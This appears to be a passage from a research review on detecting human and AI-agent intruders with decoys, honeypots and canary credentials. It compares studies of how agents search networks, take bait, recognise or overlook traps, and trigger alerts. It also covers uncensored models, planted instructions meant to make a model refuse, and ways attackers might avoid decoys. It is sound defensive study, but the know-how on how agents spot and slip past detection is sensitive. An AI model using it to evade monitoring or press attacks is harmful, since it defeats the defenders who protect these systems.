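Errors of judgement help explain why experienced people kept attacking machines that could never yield anything. In the first exercise with the three-person team, the team blamed themselves or their tools when attacks failed and didn't question whether the machines were real. Ferguson-Walter interprets behaviour like this as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits an existing belief. If someone assumes that a machine is real, a failed attack looks like a typing mistake or an unreliable tool.

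A Tularosa participant showed the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to continue with something because of the effort already invested in it. At 10:16 the participant attacked a machine, which appeared to crash. After it recovered, the participant tried again with the same result, then reported that they would make no more attempts. At 12:19 they attacked the same machine, and it crashed again.

Ferguson-Walter searched the participants' written reports for signs of seven such biases and found at least one in 52 of 138 people (38%). Only 13% of those 52 were in the group with neither decoys nor a warning. The scoring rules produce part of deception's apparent effect on bias, because they counted an attack on a decoy as confirmation bias, and people without decoys couldn't make that error. This rule also means the count can't show that confirmation bias caused the attacks on decoys. One expert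 did the scoring, and written reports probably miss many errors that people don't notice or mention.

Biases of this kind make it hard for people to stop attacking decoys just by deciding to be careful, but a person with enough knowledge and patience can avoid touching decoy machines altogether. In the last exercise with the three-person team, the researchers gave the members the decoy system's user guide and marketing material. The members still found the decoys harder to identify than they had expected, but they avoided detection by using older, slower methods.

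A careful intruder can avoid triggering a canary credential more easily than a decoy server. They may touch a decoy server while scanning a network, before they have any reason to suspect it, but they can read a canary key in a file without raising an alert and then decide whether to try it. The human trigger rate for canary credentials could therefore be well below the rate for decoy machines, even among people who explore just as widely.

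## Reaching the decoy: breadth of search and placement

An attacker has to reach a decoy to trigger it, and people who expect agents to trigger more alerts than human intruders usually assume that agents search more widely. The evidence for this is mixed. In the closest comparison so far, the people and the best agent all scanned the network widely, but the agent was better at following up on what its scans found. In other tests, agents went straight to a real weakness or stayed in one part of a network, and would have missed decoys placed elsewhere.

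### Ten professionals and an agent called ARTEMIS

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) had ten professionals and seven agents test a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Six of the agents already existed, and the researchers built the seventh, ARTEMIS. The professionals worked for up to ten hours each. Two versions of ARTEMIS, using different models, ran for 16 hours each, and the researchers scored the first ten hours. The instructions encouraged a wide search. The prompt told ARTEMIS to find and exploit every weakness it could, and the researchers told the professionals to work as they would in an ordinary penetration test.

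All ten people and ARTEMIS began by scanning the network for active machines and services. Lin and colleagues compared ARTEMIS with one of the strongest participants and found that the person opened with a heavier scan, while ARTEMIS started with lighter sweeps and then looked more closely at promising machines. A decoy server on this network would probably have recorded contact from nearly everyone, as the decoys in the Tularosa study did.

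ARTEMIS and the human participants differed more in what they did after the scan. Whenever a scan turned up something interesting, ARTEMIS's supervising model immediately sent a sub-agent to investigate. Up to eight sub-agents ran at once, with an average of 2.82. The people had no equivalent, and one of them noted a directory server as "less interesting but still worth investigating later" but never went back to it. ARTEMIS exploited the same kind of weakness straight away. If that server had been a decoy, the person would have touched it once during the scan, while the agent would have gone on to attack it.

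After breaking into a machine, the best human hackers were more likely than ARTEMIS to use it to go further, while ARTEMIS tended to report the weakness and move on. This could matter for honeytokens, because defenders often leave fake files and passwords on machines that an intruder has to break into first. An agent that moves on quickly may attack more decoy servers than a person but read fewer planted files.

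The people and ARTEMIS also found different weaknesses. Eight of the ten people found a web page that gave them remote control of a Windows machine. ARTEMIS missed this page because the agent handles graphical interfaces poorly. Both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old management server, but none of the people did, because their browsers would not load its page. Most of the other weaknesses that people found appeared in only one or two of their reports. Most attackers of either kind might therefore miss a single decoy in an obscure place.

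How long an agent searches depends heavily on its harness. GPT-5 stopped in under 20 minutes when it ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but continued for 16 hours in ARTEMIS. ARTEMIS keeps a long list of tasks, and when the supervising model decides it has found enough, the harness summarises the work and starts a new session. Two of the other agents refused the task, and a third stalled while first exploring the network.

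The study provides no trigger rates for either group. Lin and colleagues added no machines to the network and report neither contact with decoys nor a count of alerts. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. The models date from 2025, and the researchers say their samples were too small for statistical tests.

### Agents that searched too narrowly

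Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* describes tests of three models from 2025 on ten websites, each with one weakness modelled on a real incident. Wiz sells cloud security software, and Irregular evaluates the hacking abilities of AI models. The agents solved nine of the ten challenges when they were pointed at one site at a time. They solved fewer when they had to search the whole domain that hosted the sites, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much.

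The companies say that agents with this broad scope spread their efforts "haphazardly", jumping between sites, testing for superficial problems and seldom pursuing a promising lead. The experienced tester who had attempted the same challenges narrowed the search after finding something interesting. Jumping around could lead an agent to many decoy sites but few decoys deep inside any one of them. The companies compared the agents with only one person and didn't publish how many pages or machines the agents or the tester visited.

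Agents also overlooked places where defenders might plant decoys. To solve the tenth challenge, an attacker had to find credentials in the public history of a company's code. No agent looked there in any run, so a canary key in the same place would have raised no alert. Another challenge involved a folder left open to the internet. Agents wrote their own lists of folder names to try, and missed the folder whenever its name wasn't on the list.

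An investigation of a real break-in produced a similar result. Wiz Research and Irregular gave an agent three folders that an earlier scan had found on a server. The agent made about 500 tool calls in an hour, but it stayed with those folders and found nothing. A human investigator then ran a wider scan and found an exposed administration page in about five minutes. The human had an advantage, having watched the agent fail and learned where not to look. Still, the result suggests that what an agent learns at the start can limit which decoys it reaches later.

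Researchers at the Singapore Armed Forces saw agents search narrowly on a larger network. In *AEGIS*, Tung, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran two agents, both using Claude Sonnet 4.5, three times each on 46 machines built for a cyber defence exercise. One agent kept returning to minor weaknesses on a single web server instead of trying other machines. The other broke in, but then scanned only the nearest part of the internal network. The researchers judged from their own experience that skilled testers would usually have looked more widely, but they didn't test a human group.

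In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 200 failed attacks by five agent systems. In 16% of them, the agent committed to one line of attack before looking around properly. In another 12%, it kept gathering information and never acted on it. An agent that does this might touch many decoys. In a further 18%, the agent lost track of what it had learned, such as credentials it had found earlier. Such an agent could read a canary key and never try it, even though it suspected nothing. These faults are probably less common in successful attacks, since the study covered only failed ones.

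### When a real weakness is easier to reach

An agent that searches well may still have no reason to search for long. In Ghifiardi's first study, the agent took a leaked key from a debugging page of a mock web service and ignored every decoy. The key opened a set of invented records. The decoys, a backup file containing a canary key and an outdated internal service, were elsewhere on the site. In one of the two deception modes, the internal service would have given visitors endless further leads.

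The agent used a model with 9.7 billion parameters. Its two sessions, one in each mode, provide little more evidence than a single session would, because they used the same random seed and exactly the same number of requests and tokens, and the agent never visited the part of the site where the two modes differed most.

Larger models also passed over bait when they had a better lead. *AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents using four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on 15 web applications with real weaknesses. The applications were planted with 13 kinds of bait, including a password-like string, a pointer to a private script and false claims about other weaknesses. The agents ignored eight kinds and spent one or two actions on each of the other five before returning to their attack. With three attempts per application, they broke in for 29 of the 60 model-application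 pairs, both with and without the bait.

Wang and colleagues found that agents ignored bait that didn't fit their current goal, dropped leads that a quick check didn't support, and continued with attacks that were already working. But the experiment measured whether bait distracts an attacker, which is harder than detecting one. Some of the five baits that drew a brief response might still have worked as alarms.

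The same distinction applies to *AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026), which placed a decoy web address next to one with a real database flaw. The study tested eight agent systems with two models each and ran every combination three times. The agents exploited the real flaw in 46 of 48 runs without the decoy, 44 of 48 when the decoy gave a fixed response, and 38 of 48 when it adapted its replies to the agent. A decoy beside the real target therefore stopped few attacks. The results don't show how many agents touched the decoy, but at least nine must have in the adaptive condition, because they gave it a secret key of their own.

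### Putting the canary where the leak was

After the agent bypassed his decoys, Ghifiardi ran a second study in which he put the canary on the debugging page that had leaked the real key. The study had 60 sessions, 20 in each of three conditions, and used a smaller model of 4 billion parameters.

| Condition | What the debugging page returned | Sessions in which the agent stole the records | Sessions in which the agent used the canary and lost access |
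|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The real key | 20 of 20 | No canary present |
| Hardened | A "not found" error | 0 of 20 | No canary present |
| Defended | A canary key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The sessions were grouped in sets of three, one from each condition, with the same task and random seed. In all 20 sets, the agent stole the records at baseline but failed to steal them in the canary condition. If the defences had no effect, each difference would have been equally likely to go either way, and the chance of all 20 going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)²⁰, or about two in a million.

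Most of that effect came from removing the leak rather than from deception. Removing the leak prevented every theft in the hardened condition, so the canary had no thefts left to prevent. The canary did reveal the attacker and cut off the attacker's access in 19 sessions, which the hardened condition could not do. Comparing only the baseline and defended conditions would have made it look as if the canary had stopped the thefts. Ghifiardi examines the response to an alert in two further studies.

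The 19 of 20 result is also weak evidence of how widely agents search, because the prompt named the debugging page. It mainly measures how likely the agent was to use a key once it had one. Both studies used very small models on a single invented target. A larger model might suspect the key or find another way in.

Ghifiardi concludes that traps should sit on an attacker's path rather than beside it. His results fit that advice but don't prove it, because his two studies differed in model and task as well as in the canary's position. In the second study, the agent also never had a choice between a real leak and a canary. A direct test would keep the agent, task and target the same, leave a real weakness in place and move only the decoy. Researchers could run it with a framework like *Perry* (2025), which is built for trying out attackers and decoys in emulated networks and which its developers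 have used on 55 scenarios.

### Why adding decoys may not help

These experiments suggest that how likely an attacker is to reach a decoy depends on what else the attacker finds first. Extra decoys may then add little. In the earlier model, an intruder tries credentials in random order. If there is one real weakness among *k* decoys and the intruder stops on finding it, the chance of touching at least one decoy is k/(k + 1), which is 75% with three decoys and 90% with nine.

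Now suppose that in a share *s* of attacks, the attacker goes directly to the real weakness, as Ghifiardi's agent did. Only the remaining attacks involve any search, so

P(at least one touch) = (1 − s) × k/(k + 1)

If s is 60%, three decoys catch 30% of attacks and nine catch 36%. The rate can't rise above 40%, however many decoys the defender adds. Now suppose the defender fixes that weakness and puts one decoy in its place, while another weakness remains elsewhere. The 60% who go directly to the original spot all touch the decoy. The other 40% check the decoy and the remaining weakness in random order, so half of them touch the decoy too. This single decoy catches 80% of attacks, more than twice as many as the nine decoys placed elsewhere.

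The numbers are invented, and the model leaves out scans that reach many decoys at once. It also assumes that attackers stop when they find a way in, but whether they do depends on their goal. An agent looking for one set of records can stop once it has them. An agent told to list every weakness, like ARTEMIS, or to explore a whole cloud account, like those in Tracebit's tests, has a reason to continue. High trigger rates in such tests may therefore overstate how often decoys catch an agent with a narrower goal. Likewise, a human thief who finds the right file early has little reason to open the others.

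A decoy can also generate new content as the attacker explores it. In another part of the AgentSnare study, Wang and colleagues placed pointers to a fake computer where security testers routinely look. A version with fixed contents took up 15.6% of the agents' tool calls. AgentSnare, which invented files and records to suit whatever the agent was looking for, took up 49.9%. The pointers were the same in both cases, so the difference came from what the agents found inside. None of the agents broke into a real application while AgentSnare was running.

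### Using source code to choose where lures go

A defender who knows where a leak is will normally close it, so putting a decoy on the attacker's path usually means predicting where attackers will look. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to make these predictions. Before any attack, one Claude Opus 4.8 agent read an application's source code and listed up to ten places an attacker might target. A second agent used the list to design fake pages, fake web addresses, hints and honeytokens. Neither agent had a description of the real weakness. The planning typically cost about $2 per application and took 7 to 16 minutes.

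During an attack, a program monitored for three main signs: contact with a decoy, use of a honeytoken, or an attempted exploit against one of the places on the list. After any one of these, the attacker's later requests went to an isolated copy of the application. The main attacker was ARTEX, an open-source multi-agent system that criminals and spies had already used in real intrusions. Its instructions included a warning to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts.

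Without the defence, ARTEX compromised 20 of 40 applications in an existing benchmark and 15 of 20 in a new set not used in the design. With the defence, it compromised no applications in 51 valid runs, 31 on the first set and 20 on the second. The program identified ARTEX in every one of those runs, typically after five or six requests and in less than half a minute.

Decoys account for only part of this success. In 23 of the 51 runs (45%), the first sign of attack was contact with a fake page or fake web address. In the other 28, it was an attempted exploit against a real part of the application that the planner had marked as risky. The count covers only the first sign, so more than 45% of the runs may have eventually touched a decoy. Roh and colleagues didn't test monitoring the risky places without decoys, so they can't say how much the decoys contributed. They also didn't compare their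 placements with random ones.

The planner often missed the weakness that mattered. It listed the vulnerable part of the code in only 22 of 39 plans for the existing benchmark, according to a single round of labelling done with help from a language model. The researchers looked closely at 15 of the benchmark's applications that ARTEX had broken into when they were undefended. The planner had missed the real weakness in six of them, but each time ARTEX touched a decoy or attacked another listed place before reaching that weakness. In one case, ARTEX first sent 31,409 requests to an address that didn't exist.

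An attacker's wide search can therefore make up for poorly placed decoys. If the planner misses the real weakness, the defence depends on the attacker trying other things first, and an agent that goes straight to the weakness, as Ghifiardi's did, could get in unnoticed. Something similar may have happened with Claude Opus 4.8, which compromised 26 of 40 applications without the defence and five with it, even though the researchers had developed the defence using the same attacker and applications.

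ARTEX and Claude Opus 4.8 also treated planted secrets differently once they had reached them. The 110 valid runs with ARTEX covered two versions of the defence, one of which added new lures during the attack. In those runs, ARTEX reported a fake secret as genuine 30 times, and in five of those reports it correctly called something else a decoy. Claude Opus 4.8 didn't submit a fake secret in any of its 80 runs against the same two versions. The two attackers had different harnesses and instructions, and the researchers collected their answers in different ways, so the models' judgement may not fully explain the gap.

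## Judging the decoy: one questionnaire given to people and to 21 models

In 2026, Horizon3.ai gave 21 language models a questionnaire that 47 people had already answered. Each respondent saw the same material and said what they would do with it. The models chose to attack the decoys about twice as often as the people did, but they also picked out far more of the real weaknesses. They may therefore have been much more willing to mark things for attack and only slightly worse at telling decoys from real weaknesses.

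### How the questionnaire works

Researchers at the software company Dynatrace and Johannes Kepler University Linz built *Honeyquest* because testing decoys on working systems takes a lot of time. Each item is a few lines of text that an intruder might see while exploring a web application: a list of the files in a folder, an .htaccess file (which configures a common type of web server), the technical headers that a server sends with a page, or a log of the requests that a website makes. Participants mark any line they would want to examine or attack as "exploit" and any line they would avoid as "trap". They can also leave every line unmarked.

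Of the 174 items, 80 are neutral material from real systems and websites, 23 contain a sign of a real weakness, and 71 contain a decoy. Some of the items with a decoy also contain a real weakness.

One item shows four lines of a server's response. The first reports that the request succeeded, and the second names the server software. The third names an old version of PHP, the site's programming language, and the researchers count this as a real weakness. The fourth is a decoy that points to an internal service. In the researchers' example, a participant marks the fourth line for attack, then the third, and marks the second as a trap. This participant has fallen for the decoy, found the real weakness and mistaken an ordinary line for a trap. The order of the marks shows that they would attack the decoy first.

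The scoring rule is simple. If L is the set of decoy lines in an item and A is the set of lines a participant marked for attack, the participant fell for the decoy whenever

L ∩ A ≠ ∅

which means that the two sets have at least one line in common. Marking several other lines as well makes no difference. Participants knew that some items contained decoys. They also knew that nobody was scoring their accuracy, and they lost nothing by marking a decoy.

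### What the people marked

The participants were 35 security professionals, most of whom build security products, and 12 hacking competition players, mostly graduate students. They gave 3,669 answers and typically spent 19 seconds on each.

When an item contained a decoy, people marked it for attack in 37% of answers, marked it as a trap in 15%, and left it alone in the other 48%. They marked real weaknesses for attack in 44% of answers. Their suspicions were often wrong: they saw a trap in 9% of answers to neutral items, and one of the two lines that drew the most trap marks was a joke about penguins from a website's headers.

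Decoys that looked like keys and passwords were among the most tempting. People marked a fake private key for attack in 66% of answers. They marked a conspicuous file called passwords.txt as a trap in 49% of answers, but marked it for attack in 46%, which was still more often than the average decoy.

### What the models marked

Prinos, Brush and Denton of Horizon3.ai gave the same 174 items to models from ten providers. The company published the results in June 2026 as *Honeyquest for LLMs* and summarised them in its white paper, *Hacking the Hackers*. Of the models' 10,962 answers, 4,473 were about items with a decoy. The models marked the decoy for attack in 78.5% of those answers, and they found real weaknesses 77.6% of the time.

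| Material | Items with a decoy | People who took the bait | Models that took the bait |
|---|---|---|---|
| File listings | 18 | 42% | 82% |
| .htaccess files | 5 | 54% | 87% |
| Server responses | 23 | 36% | 84% |
| Web requests | 25 | 30% | 70% |
| All items with a decoy | 71 | 37% | 78.5% |

The percentages are shares of answers. The models' rate was higher for every type of material, although the .htaccess figures come from five items that all use the same decoy, a line that seems to reveal an administration page. The models answered every item, while half of the people answered 59 or fewer. This doesn't explain the gap between their rates, because weighting the people's four rates by the number of items of each type still gives 37%.

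Rates for individual models ranged from 61% for Kimi K2 Thinking to 92% for four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and another Kimi model. The white paper concludes that more capable models are no better at resisting decoys. Within two families, however, newer versions took the bait less often. The rate fell from 92% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 77% for Opus 4.7 and 73% for Opus 4.8, and from 82% for GPT-5.4 to 72% for GPT-5.5. Five models are too few to establish a trend, and some small models also had low rates. But given these declines, models released since June may not score 78.5%.

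Horizon3.ai has a direct interest in these results. Its white paper, *From Honeypots to Active Directory Tripwires*, promotes the company's own decoys, NodeZero Tripwires, and advises defenders to plant obvious bait everywhere. The company's chief executive, Snehal Antani, told reporters that decoys and a prompt response can make AI attackers "completely obsolete" (Chee, 2026, *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks*). He also conceded that a capable attacker may recognise the deception.

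The white paper overstates the comparison with people. It describes all 47 participants as red teamers, although most of the professionals built security products and the rest were competition players. It says that people "recognize" obvious credential bait 46–66% of the time, but those figures match the rates at which people marked such files for attack. It also says that every model fell for traps more often than "the best human attackers", which must be true if every model exceeds the human average, because the best people are at or below that average. The average doesn't show whether any of the 47 people took the bait as often as the most cautious model, which would be more informative.

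### Models that named a trap and attacked it

The models explained their answers, so Horizon3.ai could compare their reasoning with their choices. When a model identified a trap in its reasoning, it still marked the trap for attack 73.4% of the time and avoided it 20% of the time. The company calls this the recognition–action gap. One model, for example, called a passwords.txt file an obvious honeypot and then marked it for attack.

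Models that mentioned traps more often were no better at avoiding them. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised a trap in 98% of its reasoning and attacked 73% of the decoys, while Llama 4 Maverick recognised one in 10% and attacked 68%. Across all 21 models, the rank correlation between mentioning traps and attacking them was +0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings match perfectly. With so few models, a correlation that small could easily arise by chance (p = 0.73).

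The white paper interprets this to mean that recognising a trap reveals essentially nothing about whether a model will resist it. But the correlation compares models with one another, so any given model could still be less likely to attack the decoys it suspects than the ones it doesn't. The overall rates suggest a small difference of this kind. If the models named a trap in half of their answers about decoys and attacked in 73.4% of those, they would have to attack in 83.6% of the others to reach the overall rate of 78.5%.

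The 73.4% may also include answers in which a model suspected one line and attacked another. The white paper doesn't explain how the researchers decided that a model had identified a trap, and its three longest quotations are poor examples of the gap:

- Kimi K2.5 called two lines canaries and attacked a third, which was a decoy that it apparently didn't suspect.
- Claude Opus 4.8 attacked a decoy after writing that "nothing here is shaped like deliberate bait".
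- Claude Opus 4.7 wondered whether an ancient version of the Apache web server was a honeypot and decided that it was "worth probing". *Honeyquest* classifies that version number as a sign of a real weakness, although the item may have contained a decoy too.

There is no human figure comparable to the 73.4%, because the questionnaire recorded people's marks but not their reasoning. Someone who suspected a line but attacked it anyway looks the same in the data as someone who suspected nothing. Some participants in the Tularosa study may also have attacked decoy machines they suspected. The gap is therefore a finding about models only and doesn't show that people are better at acting on their suspicions.

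### Whether decoys distract from real weaknesses

Decoys could also help a defender by drawing attackers away from real weaknesses, even if nobody notices the alert. The *Honeyquest* researchers tested this by showing people the same weakness twice, once alone and once with a decoy added. In 216 such pairs of answers, people marked the weakness 87 times when it was alone and 68 times when the decoy was present. The ratio is

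68 / 87 = 0.78

so the decoy reduced attacks on the real weakness by 22%. People changed their minds in 37 of the pairs. They dropped the weakness in 28 and picked it up in nine, a split that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0013). Most of the effect came from two kinds of fake header. The other three decoys tested had no statistically significant effect on their own.

Models marked the real weakness 9.9% more often when a decoy was present, which was not a significant change. The white paper explains this by saying that an agent working in parallel can take both the bait and the real target, but each model in the experiment answered one prompt at a time, without tools. A simpler explanation is that a model can easily mark every promising line, while a person reading quickly may stop at the first.

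Pursuing a decoy in a live attack takes time and computing power, so decoys might still distract agents, as they seem to have done in the AgentSnare experiment. A questionnaire is therefore not enough to justify the white paper's advice to stop relying on misdirection.

### Poor judgement or a lower threshold?

A model that marks more lines will hit more decoys and more real weaknesses, whether or not it can tell them apart. If an item has 12 lines, including one decoy and one real weakness, someone who marks nine lines at random has a 75% chance of hitting each, which is close to the models' scores on both. The models were probably more selective than this, since their quoted reasoning includes grounds for choosing particular lines. But a high rate of falling for decoys doesn't by itself show poor judgement.

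A standard calculation from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate judgement from willingness to respond, gives a rough idea of how much the threshold matters. Assume that lines vary in how attractive they look, that this variation follows a bell curve, and that an attacker marks every line above some threshold. Let z(p) be the number of standard deviations that corresponds to a marking rate of p. For the people, the average difference in attractiveness between real weaknesses and decoys is

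z(0.44) − z(0.37) = −0.15 − (−0.33) = 0.18

so real weaknesses looked slightly more attractive than decoys. Now suppose the people kept the same judgement but lowered their threshold until they marked 77.6% of real weaknesses, as the models did. Their score for decoys would become

z(0.776) − 0.18 = 0.76 − 0.18 = 0.58

which corresponds to a rate of 72%. The models' actual rate was 78.5%. A lower threshold alone could therefore account for about 35 of the 41.5 percentage points between people and models, leaving about 7 for poorer judgement.

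The split is only approximate. Random variation in the people's answers alone means the 72% could be anywhere from about 67% to 76%, and the questionnaire has only 23 items with a real weakness and no decoy. The calculation also assumes bell curves. Still, in this calculation, a single cause explains why the models did so much better at finding weaknesses and so much worse at avoiding decoys.

For some items, better judgement couldn't have helped. A file called private-key.pem appears as a decoy in some listings and as a real weakness in others. People marked it for attack in 66% of answers when it was a decoy and 67% when it was real. For a backup file, the rate was 61% in both cases. An attacker who wants to find every real key therefore has to try some fake ones too. *Honeyquest* acknowledges that participants often can't tell decoys from weaknesses without more context, so the study measured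 which lines looked attractive to them, not whether they identified each item correctly.

The models' answers to neutral items would be a better test. People marked at least one line for attack in 44% of their answers to neutral items, and averaged 1.8 marks of either kind per answer across the whole questionnaire. Some said afterwards that it was better to mark too much than too little. If the models marked far more lines than people did when nothing was planted, a lower threshold would be the likely explanation. The white paper reports neither figure for the models.

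Comparing first choices would also help, because it removes the advantage of unlimited marks. When people marked several lines for attack and one was a decoy, they ranked the decoy first in only 36% of cases. The white paper lists a test of the models' first marks among its methods but gives no result. Researchers could also allow only one mark per item, or deduct points for decoys as the HackIT simulator did.

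The reason an agent acts on a decoy may matter to a defender, because a threshold for acting is probably easier to change than poor judgement. An operator could tell an agent to leave anything doubtful alone, or the agent could become more selective when each action uses some of its budget. The models in this study all received the same prompt, so the results don't show how much either change would affect their rates. hrbrmstr points out that the findings conflict with a Tracebit experiment in which a warning about decoys sharply reduced agents' success.

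### A mark is not an alert

Marking a file in the questionnaire means wanting to examine or attack it, but doesn't show whether the respondent would try a key found inside. The 78.5% is therefore closer to a rate of touching decoys than to a rate of using canary credentials, and even that reading assumes that models would act in line with their answers.

The rate also does not show whether an attacker would reach the decoy. According to hrbrmstr, the Horizon3.ai researchers called for follow-up tests that give the models a full harness. The questionnaire covers only the exploratory stage of an attack, and an agent that has already gained access may have less reason to try a doubtful password.

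Some evidence suggests that the questionnaire predicts which decoys people prefer. Participants ranked the names of three files that other researchers had placed on public file-sharing sites in the same order as the strangers who tried to download them. But a correct ranking of three files doesn't mean that 37% of real intruders would open the average decoy, and there is no similar check for models. *Honeyquest*'s first author has since written in *Beyond Guesswork* (Kahlhofer and Krieger, 2026) that methods for measuring how well deception works "remain underdeveloped".

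### Agents facing live honeypots

In a separate experiment, *Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues, 2026) gave agents real tools to attack honeypots built to imitate 16 small web applications. A language model wrote the reply to every request, so there was no real application to break into. The experiment covered four combinations of harness and model, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each agent had a specific goal, such as changing an administrator's password, and was told that the application might be a honeypot and that it could report this and stop.

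On average, the agents reported a honeypot in 24% of these encounters. They were much better at detecting simple honeypots that replied according to fixed rules. The same agents broke into between 59% and 99% of vulnerable real applications, so a general lack of skill doesn't explain the low rate for the more realistic honeypots. Gemini CLI detected more honeypots than the other agents but also mistook many real applications for honeypots.

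How well a decoy imitates a real application matters a great deal, and a few lines of text can't capture that. Agents usually based their reports on how an application had behaved over several requests. When Vero and colleagues told the honeypot to convince attackers that it was secure, the average number of requests rose from 79 to 102, but the detection rate also rose, from 24% to 45%. Telling it to manipulate the attacking agent with hidden instructions raised detection to 50% and shortened the encounters.

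The 24% can't be compared directly with the recognition–action gap. Reporting a honeypot ended the attack, so an agent that had suspicions but carried on counted as having missed it. The share of agents that suspected something may therefore have been higher. The agents that did report a trap acted on their suspicion, which the models in the Horizon3.ai study seldom did, perhaps because these agents' instructions explicitly allowed them to stop.

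When the researchers added the warning about honeypots to instructions that had mentioned only the attack, success against real applications changed little for three of the four agents and rose from 55% to 69% for the other. An attacker could therefore ask an agent to be suspicious without missing many real targets, although false suspicions would still be a problem for an agent like Gemini CLI.

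Vero and colleagues tested no people, and they note that human experts might have produced different results. The experiment measured whether agents recognised the honeypots, which matters less for raising an alarm than for studying an attacker. Every agent had to contact the honeypot to attack it, and even the simple honeypots received an average of 31 requests. A defender who raises an alert at first contact would have detected all of them, including the agents that later recognised the trap.

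## Using the decoy: canary hits in live cloud attack runs

Agents rarely take over a realistic cloud account without touching a decoy. In tests by Tracebit, 95.9% of the agents that gained administrator access had already set off a canary, which is Tracebit's term for any decoy that raises an alert. In a later test, teams of agents running the attack framework ARTEX touched a canary in all 59 runs. These are the best figures available for whole attacks by agents, but Tracebit sells canaries and built the test accounts itself. At least some of the alerts came from agents reading a decoy rather than trying to log in with it. The tests also had no human attackers for comparison.

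### Inside the range

Each attack takes place in a separate copy of a company's AWS environment, with about 300 resources such as storage folders, databases, servers and stored secrets. Tracebit gives each environment a consistent background that covers what the business does, who has access and where the valuable data is. The most complex one imitates a pharmaceutical company. Tracebit can run 120 copies at once, which lets many agents attack identical targets.

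The agent starts with access keys for an identity that has few permissions, much like an intruder who has stolen an ordinary employee's keys. In the version Tracebit described in July 2026, deliberate configuration mistakes opened ten routes to further access. On one route, the agent changes a badly protected permissions policy to make itself an administrator. On another, it overwrites the code of a small cloud program and gets the account to run it. On a third, it reads secrets and settings across the account to collect working credentials.

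The third route has a fake secret on it, so an agent that takes that route will probably set off an alert. An agent on the first route could in principle become an administrator without opening any secret. Tracebit's choice of which routes to include therefore affects the trigger rate.

The company also had some trouble building the range. Agents noticed that an imitation of AWS was fake, and the scoring software missed some successful attacks. Those omissions could make the share of successful attacks that raised an alert look too high or too low, depending on whether the missed attacks had touched a canary.

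### What the June benchmark measured

The June 2026 benchmark covered ten models and 951 runs. Brucato reports that agents took an average of 14 minutes to gain administrator access. A Tracebit newsletter describes the same 14 minutes as the average time to a "critical action", which might come before administrator access. Either way, the average can include only the runs that reached that point.

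The precision of the 95.9% figure also depends on the number of successful attacks. There must have been between 49 and 951, because no fraction with a denominator below 49 rounds to 95.9% and the benchmark had 951 runs in total. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval is 86% for 49 successful attacks and 94% for 951. Even at 86%, the great majority of successful agents would have touched a canary before doing serious damage.

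About one in 24 successful attacks reached its first critical action without an alert. Those agents may have gone straight to a real weakness, as the agent in Ghifiardi's first study did. If so, few did this in Tracebit's account, perhaps because the company had left clues to the attack routes for agents to find while exploring.

The percentage mostly describes strong attackers, because weak ones seldom succeed. In July, Tracebit ran the five most capable models from the benchmark in accounts with no decoys. Claude Opus 4.8 gained administrator access in 93% of runs and GLM 5.2 in 64%, and the average for all five was 57%. Smaller models did much worse in the 82 runs in Tracebit's *Context Bombs Against Abliterated AI Models*. Qwen3.8-27B, which anyone can download, gained administrator access in 20.5% of its runs. Versions that a developer had altered to refuse fewer requests gained that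 access in 2.3% of runs, or one in 43. Tracebit warns that the set-ups differed, so the alteration may not explain the whole gap.

Criminals have shown interest in altered models of this kind. A figure based only on successful attacks would leave out nearly all of their runs. A defender would still want to know about those runs, because a failed attack that sets off a canary reveals an intruder who might try again with a better model.

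### One fake secret among 300 resources

The July experiment provides indirect evidence about failed attacks. Tracebit placed one decoy in the account, a fake entry in the AWS service that stores passwords and keys, and received an alert whenever anyone read it. In the company's illustration of an attack, the agent lists the names of the account's 21 secrets and begins to fetch their contents. The chance of reading the decoy would be about 5% if the agent opened one secret at random, and would rise to 100% if it opened them all.

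The agents apparently opened most of them. Suppose that in a share *u* of runs, the agent never reads the decoy. Nothing distinguishes such a run from one in an account without a decoy, where agents completed at least one attack route 91% of the time. The share of runs that succeed without raising an alert should therefore be

0.91 × *u*

Tracebit observed no such runs. When something never happens in *n* independent runs, its true rate is probably below 3/*n*. If about half of the 152 runs contained the decoy, that limit is 3/76, or about 4%, and *u* is probably no more than about 4% either. The agents would then have read the fake secret in at least 95% of runs, including the failures.

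This estimate is probably a little high because the agents that explore least are the most likely to miss the decoy and may also be worse at attacking. If those agents succeeded only half the time, *u* could be as high as 8%. Even so, a single decoy among 300 resources seems to have caught nearly every agent, which is more impressive than a high rate in an account full of decoys.

However, reading the secret only counts as touching the decoy. The agents had no canary credential to use, because the secret instead contained text designed to make the model refuse to continue. The result therefore can't show how often an agent that finds a planted password will log in with it. The most direct evidence for that is still Ghifiardi's small experiment, in which the agent used a canary key in 19 of 20 sessions.

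### ARTEX touched a canary in every run

ARTEX gives a team of agents a shared goal and lets them work out how to reach it. Its developer withdrew the original code in October 2026, but modified copies were already circulating. In November, Tracebit tested one of these copies, called AntiFox, with six models. The target cloud account contained canaries and nine extra lures, which Tracebit calls Context Bombs, meant to waste an agent's time or steer it away from real targets.

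| Model | Runs | Median time to first canary touch | Runs that reached an objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 10 | 1 min 31 s | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10 | 1 min 46 s | 2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 9 | 2 min 43 s | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 10 | 3 min 54 s | 1 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 10 | 4 min 6 s | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 12 min 36 s | 0 |

In 48 of the 59 runs, the agents never reached an objective such as gaining administrator access or opening protected data, but they touched a canary in all of those runs too. Including failed attacks gives this result a clear advantage over the 95.9% from June, which covers only successful ones.

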